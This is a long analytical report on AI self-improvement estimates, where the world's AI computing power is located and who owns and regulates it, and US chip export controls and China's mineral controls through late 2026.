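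The estimate has a wide margin of error. The third step is the best measured, but there are almost no direct data for the first, partly because no AI company publishes how much it spends on running AI for research. In a note about the paper, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems and employs two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. METR adds that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. The paper finds ample evidence that the 9% has been rising.

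The estimate also leaves out the loop in which revenue pays for chips (similar to Sytsma's μ) because Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly. If it were included, the research loop would not need to be as strong.

There are several reasons why an acceleration might start and then stop:

- *Human judgement.* AI agents may do only some parts of research, so that people become the bottleneck for the rest.
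- *Experiments.* One estimate is that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Cheap AI researchers would still have to wait for chips.
- *Easy gains.* AI may improve some algorithms far more than others. If a piece of code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, the most anyone can do is double it.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. Many researchers have remarked that agents have so far picked the low-hanging fruit, which could look like a fast acceleration until only the harder improvements are left.

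### What the laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI report steep rises in their own use of AI for coding. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the first release of its coding tool. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. He guesses that a jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

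Lines of code and dollars spent are poor measures of research. An engineer with an AI agent may write longer code, or code that a person would not have bothered to write. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported roughly fourfold gains for its Mythos model. Both figures are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues find them hard to interpret beyond the upward trend.

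A direct test showed more modest gains from AI. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and by the time METR studied it, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. As The Decoder reports, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an entry from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. Although the contest was already so optimised that further gains were hard for anyone, and a small model isn't a frontier one, the test measures results, which lines of code do not.

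Even strong self-improvement inside AI companies might not create large differences in income between countries. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that help with the rest of the economy. AI does best at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code faster, and could improve quickly at these while progressing slowly in other work. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to add 1.4% to productivity over the next three. Both the reported and the expected gains are far below the growth that either model needs for one country to leave the others behind.

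The loop that Cunningham and colleagues measure concerns how fast AI as a whole improves, while Sytsma's λx concerns whether the leader gets further ahead. λx is positive only if the leader benefits from the loop more than the follower does. A Chinese laboratory that uses coding agents almost as good as the American ones will speed up its research almost as much. The American lead would reinforce itself if companies kept their best models for internal use, or if followers had to wait a long time for comparable ones.

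A follower that gets equally good tools some months later would still have reason to care about the 15% threshold, because beyond it the same delay sets the follower back further each year, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example.

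## Where AI computing power is, and who controls it

In Sytsma's model, scarce hardware can protect a lead because a poorer follower can't afford as many chips. How well this describes real countries depends on where the world's AI chips are, who owns them and who uses them. A country may host many chips but own or use few of them. Malaysia, for example, hosts chips that Chinese companies use.

### How much compute there is

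Analysts use H100-equivalents to count different AI chips in a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip on arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, so a chip rated three times as fast counts as three. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI chips at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, having grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which infers chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. It covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, though the data for the last three begin only in 2024.

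The true total was probably higher. Stanford's series rises by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, which suggests that some sales were missing when Stanford compiled it. In April 2026 Epoch estimated that Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

Both figures are now well out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach 43 to 50 million by the end of 2026.

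Rated speed is also an imperfect measure because chips differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data, both of which matter for running AI agents. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when global rated computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Which countries it is in

In May 2025 Epoch AI added up the performance of the large chip clusters it knew about and found that about three-quarters of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch finds clusters through news reports, company announcements and other public sources, so its total leaves out undisclosed sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

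In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records and domestic production that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China makes itself) and about 18% in all other countries. This estimate is the better guide to national totals because customs records can capture chips bound for secret sites. The 72% figure doesn't show that the American share has fallen from 75%, because the two estimates use methods too different to compare.

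Customs records can place chips in the wrong country, because chips can move on after they arrive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch thinks the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Simple counts of data centres can be very misleading. Stanford, using a commercial directory, lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. China ranks fourth only because the directory counts a small facility and a giant AI campus equally, as Stanford points out.

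### Which companies own it

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest operators of cloud data centres, all American (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, with 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them from TPUs, the chips it designs itself.

Most developers of frontier models don't own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026). OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its compute from Google and Amazon. A country could therefore have a leading AI developer and still depend on another country's cloud companies.

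The distinction between where computing power is and who controls it matters most for China. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, and their share had been falling. This estimate excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

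Smuggled and rented chips add substantially to estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the world total was 20 million, the median would raise China's share from about 5% to about 8%. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also counts rented compute and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of 20 million. ChinaTalk got almost the same number by adding up supply and by working backwards from what Chinese models need, but it claims to be right only within an order of magnitude.

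The main estimates for the two countries are:

| What Epoch measured | Date | United States | China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Misses undisclosed sites |
| Chips since 2022, by location | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | Chips can move after customs |
| Chips, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | Leaves out smuggled and rented compute |

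China's share is uncertain by a factor of almost three, but on every measure the United States has at least five times as much.

### Why plans make the Gulf look bigger

The Gulf states rank far higher than the table suggests when planned data centres are counted. The 2025 version of Epoch's cluster list includes planned as well as working sites. The largest project that Epoch rated likely was the second phase of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, due in 2030. Epoch listed it at 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025. The list also included two sites in Saudi Arabia, one of about 5 million H100-equivalents due in 2031 and one of about 1.5 million due in 2030.

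Epoch calls these very rough estimates. It based them on each site's planned power and completion date, assuming that later chips will do more with the same electricity, so projects due later get higher estimates per gigawatt. The Abu Dhabi campus, which is due later, therefore gets 4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, while a one-gigawatt data centre that Reliance Industries plans in India for 2027 gets 1.1 million.

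Electrical power is a more cautious measure, since it doesn't depend on guesses about future chips. Five gigawatts is about a sixth of the 29.6 gigawatts that Stanford estimates for the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. That would still be a very large project, but other countries will have built a lot more by 2030.

Adding up planned sites also risks counting some of them twice. Epoch's list has a separate entry for Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI that is part of the same Abu Dhabi campus. Chinese plans are mostly missing, and the Federal Reserve omitted China from its chart of planned clusters to 2030 because it had so little information. Comparisons of planned capacity in the Gulf and China are therefore unreliable, because the Gulf states publicise their plans and China doesn't.

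Some of the plans will also fail. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and found reports of delays, cancellations, trouble finding customers or similar setbacks for 12% of them. The real rate is probably higher, because companies have little reason to publicise a stalled project.

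### Location, ownership and chips

A country that does build data centres may still not control them. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper by Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford, divides "compute sovereignty" into three levels:

- *Location:* how much AI compute is on the country's territory
- *Ownership:* the nationality of the companies that own those data centres
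- *Chips:* the nationality of the companies that supply the AI chips inside them.

An Oxford group counted cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres that a cloud company offers to customers as one location. The count covers nine providers with about 70% of the public cloud market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these providers had 225 regions, of which 132 offered AI chips, in 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had infrastructure for training models.

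Ownership of AI computing power is much more concentrated than its location. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports that American companies run 87 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Even fewer countries have their own suppliers of AI chips. Huawei recently overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least in rated speed, but nearly every other country relies on American designs.

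Counting cloud regions shows who is present in a market better than how much compute they have. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins's earlier census, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), found that in October 2023 China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22. But eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, then the best chip for training, were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. The researchers couldn't count the chips in each region because cloud companies keep those numbers secret. The people they interviewed thought American regions probably had more chips of any given type.

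The method also leaves out private clusters, such as those Meta uses for its own models, and the 2023 census left out Google's TPUs. It is most useful for finding out which countries' developers can rent compute at home.

### Malaysia on each level

Malaysia has become a major hub for AI computing power. In October 2023 it had one cloud region with AI chips, and those chips were a 2017 model. According to *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, a UA.News summary of a Deutsche Welle report, 16 of the country's 27 new data centres are in the southern state of Johor, which has fairly cheap electricity and connections to undersea cables.

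Malaysia does much less well on ownership of computing power. Alibaba's cloud business has six data centres in Malaysia, three of them in Johor, and ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, also uses capacity there. Some Chinese companies rent computing power in Malaysia and its neighbours to use American chips that they can't legally import. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that data centres abroad would provide about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of the year, with three-quarters of that foreign capacity in Southeast Asia.

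Malaysia has the least control over chips. The most advanced ones are American designs, and since November 2026 exporters have needed an American licence to ship them there, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The same rule covers Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also requires a licence to supply any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents, and existing providers have 90 days to get one. The American government can therefore restrict who uses a data centre in Johor even if its owner, its tenant and the Malaysian government all object.

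The rule also favours American owners. An exporter doesn't need a licence to ship chips to those five countries if the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments every month. This makes it easier for an American cloud company to expand in Johor than for a Malaysian one.

Malaysia can still tax the data centres, set the price of their electricity and refuse planning permission. These powers are enough to bargain for jobs and revenue, but they would be less useful for securing its own developers' access to the best chips or for staying out of the dispute between Washington and Beijing.

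### Whose law applies

Governments can claim legal authority over computing power based on where it is or who owns it. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state can regulate what happens on its soil. Under the nationality principle, it can also regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. A data centre in Germany run by an American company therefore falls under both German and American law.

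The United States and China both apply the nationality principle to data. Richardson and colleagues report that each has passed laws requiring its companies to comply with government requests for data, wherever they store it. If a European government keeps its records in a local data centre run by an American or Chinese company, they are still within reach of that company's home government.

To estimate how far American jurisdiction extends, Richardson and colleagues took a figure from Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. They then used the investment value of the projects in their own dataset as a stand-in for computing capacity elsewhere. American companies operated 48% of it, so the total is:

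0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

For data centres with reported AI uses, the American share was 56% abroad and 80% in total. Chinese companies operated 5% of the value, but they were the only operators with recorded investment in eight countries, and were most common in African and South Asian countries such as Zambia and Bangladesh.

The estimate uses data that end in the third quarter of 2024 and include unbuilt projects. Projects in China are under-reported, which would make the American share look too high. But the share could also be too low, because 36% of the investment value had no identified operator. American companies ran about 75% of the value with a known operator, and if that held for the rest, American jurisdiction would reach almost 90%.

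Epoch's customs-based data lead to a similar estimate. If 72% of AI compute is in the United States, 18% is outside both the United States and China, and American companies run half of that 18%, the American total is 81%. Both methods make the same assumption about overseas operators, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but it suggests the result doesn't depend heavily on the Synergy figure.

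A legal claim over a company gives a government less power than direct control, since laws that compel the company to hand over data don't automatically let the government order it to cut off a foreign customer. Richardson and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that cloud companies could keep records of how customers use compute and enforce rules on them, but they expect the United States would probably have to negotiate its claims with host countries. The host country can send police to the data center, while the home government can prosecute the company at its headquarters. A company caught between the two has to decide which it fears more, and most American companies are likely to fear Washington more, as Planet Labs did.

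### Whether compute is spreading

Compute is spreading in the sense that more of it exists almost everywhere. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents in a year, and countries other than the United States and China keep an 18% share, their total grows from 3.6 million to 9 million. A country that kept a tenth of their total would go from 360,000 to 900,000, enough for a lot of useful AI work.

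There is little sign that their share is growing. The hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points in less than two years. The Oxford group found AI chips in cloud regions in 30 countries in 2023 and 33 in a later census, but that census covered nine providers instead of six, which may explain the increase.

The 2024 paper offers two explanations for the American lead, which imply different forecasts. The first is that new chips reach the United States, where Nvidia has its strongest distribution network, before other countries. The second is that early demand was concentrated in the United States, and economies of scale have kept the data centres there. If the first explanation is right, other countries might be expected to catch up.

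But, as with copying, a fixed delay sets a country back more when growth is fast. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a country that always gets its chips a year late will always have 60% less than if they had arrived on time. The two explanations can therefore fit the same national shares for years, and only a slowdown in the build-out would distinguish them.

The regions also differ in who would own what they build:

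- *The Gulf.* The Emirati company G42 is to build the Abu Dhabi campus and run it in partnership with several American companies, so location would spread much further than control.
- *Asia.* Reliance would own its data centre in India, though with Nvidia chips inside. Richardson and colleagues also found more than $10 billion of existing or planned projects in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable American or Chinese operator.
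- *Europe.* France has plans for a one-gigawatt campus with Emirati investment, and the French company Sesterce has announced several smaller sites. European companies ran only six of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips in the Oxford count.

Ownership is most likely to spread in Asian countries with large industrial companies of their own. Across Richardson and colleagues' whole dataset, projects with a confirmed domestic operator made up only 11% of the investment value outside the United States, or 19% when counting only AI projects. These shares could be too low, because domestic companies may also run some of the projects with no known operator. Where ownership does spread, dependence on American chips usually remains. Every AI project in the dataset with chip information used American designs.

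### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. Hosting compute can therefore expose a country to attack in a conflict between other states, especially if a company from one of those states owns the data centre. Whatever Iran's exact reasons for choosing these targets, neither host government had any say over Amazon's ties to the United States.

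The host country is also likely to suffer more than the owner. Amazon can serve many of its customers from other countries, but a Bahraini bank or ministry that has to keep its data at home can't move as easily. In the October 2023 census, Bahrain had one cloud region from the six largest providers, and the UAE had three. None of these four regions then offered the AI chips the researchers looked for, so they mattered more for ordinary computing than for training frontier models.

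The planned Abu Dhabi campus would put 5 gigawatts of computing on ten square miles of land within reach of the same weapons. If American AI companies came to rely on it, an attack would damage the United States as well as the UAE. That gives Washington a reason to defend the UAE, but also a reason to keep its most important systems at home. In April 2026 Epoch judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's main shipping route, probably wouldn't derail the worldwide AI build-out, but could slow the expansion of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

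This makes it less likely that money and cheap energy will be enough to make the Gulf a centre of AI. The American mainland has far more compute and is much harder for a regional power to attack, so safety is another advantage for the United States, which already leads. The risk of attack also gives Gulf investors a reason to invest more in data centres elsewhere, such as the French campus. Like American companies in Abu Dhabi, they would then own compute that another government can regulate, but their own governments would not control the chips, as Washington does.

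## Supply-chain chokepoints and export controls

Authority over chips and data centres gives a government power over other countries only if those countries can't get them elsewhere. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers can perform, so whoever controls it can withhold its output from others. AI depends on several chokepoints in different countries. The United States has used its chokepoints against China since 2022, and China has used its own against the United States. In June 2026 an American order also led a company to withdraw two finished models worldwide.

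### Who can withhold what

Akimitsu scores each step of the chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, where a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a score gives the equivalent number of equal-sized sellers. A score of 4,174, for example, is like a market with 2.4 equal sellers. These are his figures as of July 2026:

| Step | Largest supplier | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | One provider | 19% | About 1,150 |
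| Cloud computing | Top three companies | 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Top three companies | 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | The largest of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | About 57% | 4,174 |
| AI chips | Nvidia | About 86% | Not calculated |
| Most advanced fabrication | Taiwan, mainly TSMC | 92% | Not calculated |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | About 10,000 |
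| Cobalt refining | China | 79% | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | China | 90% | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | China | 93% | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | China | 99% | 9,804 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Rare earths are a group of metals used to make strong magnets for products such as motors and wind turbines.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, from the finished model towards the raw inputs. This is broadly right, but copper mining scores only 1,206, and lithography scores higher than any mineral. He also counts companies for models, cloud and chips, but countries for minerals. Counting by country always gives a score at least as high as counting by company, because the shares of each country's companies are added together before squaring.

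Countries are a better unit than companies for measuring the balance of power among states at every stage of the supply chain. The top three cloud companies are all American and have a combined share of 63%, so the country score for cloud computing would be at least 63², or about 3,970, compared with 1,410 when companies are the unit. Akimitsu calculates a country score for developers of frontier models, which rose from about 2,980 in 2023 to about 5,540 in 2026, although the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. So concentration still rises upstream when countries are the unit, but less steeply, and the United States and China also have strong positions downstream.

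Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compare China with a bloc they call the G7+. They rate China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. They rate the G7+ dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and slightly ahead in connectivity. They rate the two sides equal in AI models. But ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Nvidia answer to four different governments, so the G7+'s strength in semiconductors depends on those governments acting together.

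### Whose power a chokepoint is

Farrell and Newman call the use of such positions "weaponized interdependence". As Akimitsu summarizes their 2019 article, the chokepoint effect is the power to deny adversaries access, and the panopticon effect is the power to gather information.

Both effects depend on jurisdiction, but the Netherlands and Taiwan may have less power over AI than this suggests, because larger allies can put pressure on them. Suppose a small country earns $10 billion a year from machines that its customers need to make $500 billion of chips. If it stopped sales, its customers could lose fifty times as much as it did. But if a large ally buys $100 billion of its other exports and guarantees its defence, the ally can threaten it with far greater losses than the $10 billion it earns from the machines, and so has a good chance of deciding who gets the machines.

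TSMC manufactures Nvidia's H200, a chip for training and running AI models, in Taiwan, but the American government decides whether Nvidia may sell it to China. Under rules from January 2026, H200s bound for China also had to pass independent testing in the United States, and the American government charged a 25% tariff on chips that entered the country on the way.

The small country still gains some protection, because an ally that can't replace the country's factories has a strong reason to defend it. It can also win modest concessions, as South Korea did when it obtained waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix. But this falls far short of setting terms for the large powers.

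China, by contrast, has its refineries on its own territory, a large economy, and no ally that guarantees its security. It can decide for itself when to withhold minerals, although it has to expect retaliation. The same chokepoint would probably be much less useful to a country the size of Belgium.

### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls. It has changed direction several times:

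- **October 2022:** BIS began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and later tightened the restrictions.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into tiers with different access to chips and also covered some models' trained parameters. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.
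- **December 2025:** After meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS changed its policy to match in January 2026.
- **November 2026:** BIS extended the controls to Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries, and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

The controls on China have lasted much longer than the Diffusion Rule, an attempt to ration chips to the whole world that never took practical effect.

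The H200 policy produced few sales. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity American customers received. Buyers also had to screen their own users. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

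Reluctance at the top of BIS doesn't seem to have been the reason. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation, which found that BIS had approved dozens of questionable buyers, including one whose address was an empty building.

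The Chinese government was the larger obstacle. In August it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the H200s that the United States had allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026) reports that the United States let Chinese buyers use their H200s only inside China. A company that obeyed both governments could therefore use few of the chips.

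By November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to cross the border, while several major Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the H200 and related chips in the quarter that ended in late October. That is only $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips, a small fraction of their price, so either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of them as sold or the reported stock is too high. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China.

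### The rules in December 2026

The November rule is the biggest expansion of the controls since 2022. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes an Institute for Progress forecast that rented data centres abroad would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%.

The rule also applies after the first sale, which matters as much as its threshold of about 760 H100-equivalents and its licences for Malaysia and four other countries, both described earlier. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that already has American chips needs authorisation if it later begins giving a Chinese company more than the permitted amount of computing power. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't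 avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites.

The rule also covers customers from third countries that train or provide models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users.

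Export controls have a panopticon effect as well as a chokepoint effect, because the American government will be better placed to find out who rents computing power in Johor or São Paulo. Exporters must keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. If a data centre won't provide this information, the exporter has to treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. American companies that want to avoid the licence requirement in the five countries have to report every month.

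The rule's legal basis is less secure than its reach suggests. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity wasn't an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to this history and to the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule, which the law firm reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

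BIS expected the rule to take effect on 19 November. On that schedule, the position in December 2026 is:

- Chinese companies can't legally buy Nvidia's Blackwell or Rubin chips, the two generations after the H200's.
- BIS can license H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia has stopped making them.
- Exporters need a licence to supply data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.
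- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia and the four other countries, unless the buyer is American.
- The Diffusion Rule's tiers no longer exist, even on paper.

### Evidence that the controls work

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, its cooling equipment and company disclosures. Its capacity was 19,000 in June 2025 and grew more than fourfold in 14 months.

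Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Amazon's 2023 cluster of H100s needed about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so Huawei uses roughly two-thirds more electricity for the same rated speed. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and can supply the extra power. Cheap power makes up for some of the weakness of Chinese chips, but not for a shortage of them.

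One site is weak evidence about a whole country, since there may be larger ones that Epoch hasn't found. Huawei's total production is better evidence. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are on average more than six times as powerful, so the estimated totals are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the upper end of Epoch's range. Including other Chinese chipmakers would not obviously raise China's share, because Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips.

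Memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by the source of its memory:

| Memory | Huawei chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is easier to make, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei can't legally replace, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese memory production is growing, and the gap with Nvidia in usable high-bandwidth memory could shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia also gets more computing power out of each gigabyte, and Epoch expects that advantage to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output of computing power in 2028 would therefore be about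 1% of Nvidia's (11 × 9 = 99).

Smuggling memory chips could raise Huawei's output, but not enough to match Nvidia's. Epoch estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as China produced for it in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

Lithography is a second limit. Without ASML's most advanced machines, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC packs about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch doubts that China will produce comparable machines of its own before 2030. I think the controls on machines and memory have limited China more than the controls on finished chips, because Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them in Malaysia but would find it very hard to smuggle in the equipment for a chip factory.

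CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the strongest claims for the controls. It argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, because a hundred times that is 88 million, almost four times what Nvidia will make that year. CFR may be starting from a much lower figure for Huawei. Its other main claim, that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, fits Epoch's numbers better. Three million H200s are about three million H100-equivalents, more than three times Huawei's output for 2026.

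### Evidence that they backfire

Critics of the controls, above all Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese competitors. Nvidia had 66% of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2024, and analysts at Bernstein thought its share could fall to about 8% in the coming years. TrendForce, a market research firm, projected that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% in 2026 and that Chinese suppliers would win about half of it. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before.

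Chinese demand is strong enough to support very large chip orders. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a reported plan for a one-gigawatt site. At Horinger's efficiency, a gigawatt of computers would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. Huawei would have to spread such an order over several years or turn other customers away.

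Huawei is already competitive with Nvidia on some measures. If its new Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it can move as much data to and from memory per dollar as Nvidia's B300, a measure that matters a lot when a model is generating text. But Nvidia still offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and its software makes fuller use of the hardware.

Investors seem to expect the November rule to hurt Chinese AI developers, which need chips, and help SMIC, which makes them. The day after the rule's release, shares in the developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8%, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9%.

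A rising share of the Chinese market doesn't mean China is catching up, though. Huawei could supply every customer in China and still leave them with far less computing power than their American rivals. World sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a company that roughly doubles its number of chips may still lose ground.

The strongest evidence that the controls have backfired is the stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which has about as much computing power as two-thirds of Huawei's production for the year. The American government had reportedly licensed their sale, but the Chinese government kept them out even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. It apparently prefers a slower build-up with Chinese chips to a faster one that Washington could interrupt. China had been supporting its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls didn't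 create that preference, but they gave the government a very good reason for it.

The export controls seem to have limited China's computing power this decade, while strengthening its effort to do without American suppliers in the next. The shortage of chips may not have held back Chinese models to the same degree, because developers can partly make up for it with better methods.

### China's mineral controls

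China has used its own chokepoint in the same way. It put gallium and germanium, another metal used in semiconductors, under export licensing in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. The price of gallium outside China then rose sharply. Under an October 2025 truce between Trump and Xi, China suspended the ban until 27 November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* reports that a separate truce on rare earths expires on 10 January 2027.

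This leverage appears to have won China a concession. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. The arrangement lasted about a year. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and in November 2026 BIS issued the rule on rented chips, days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day.

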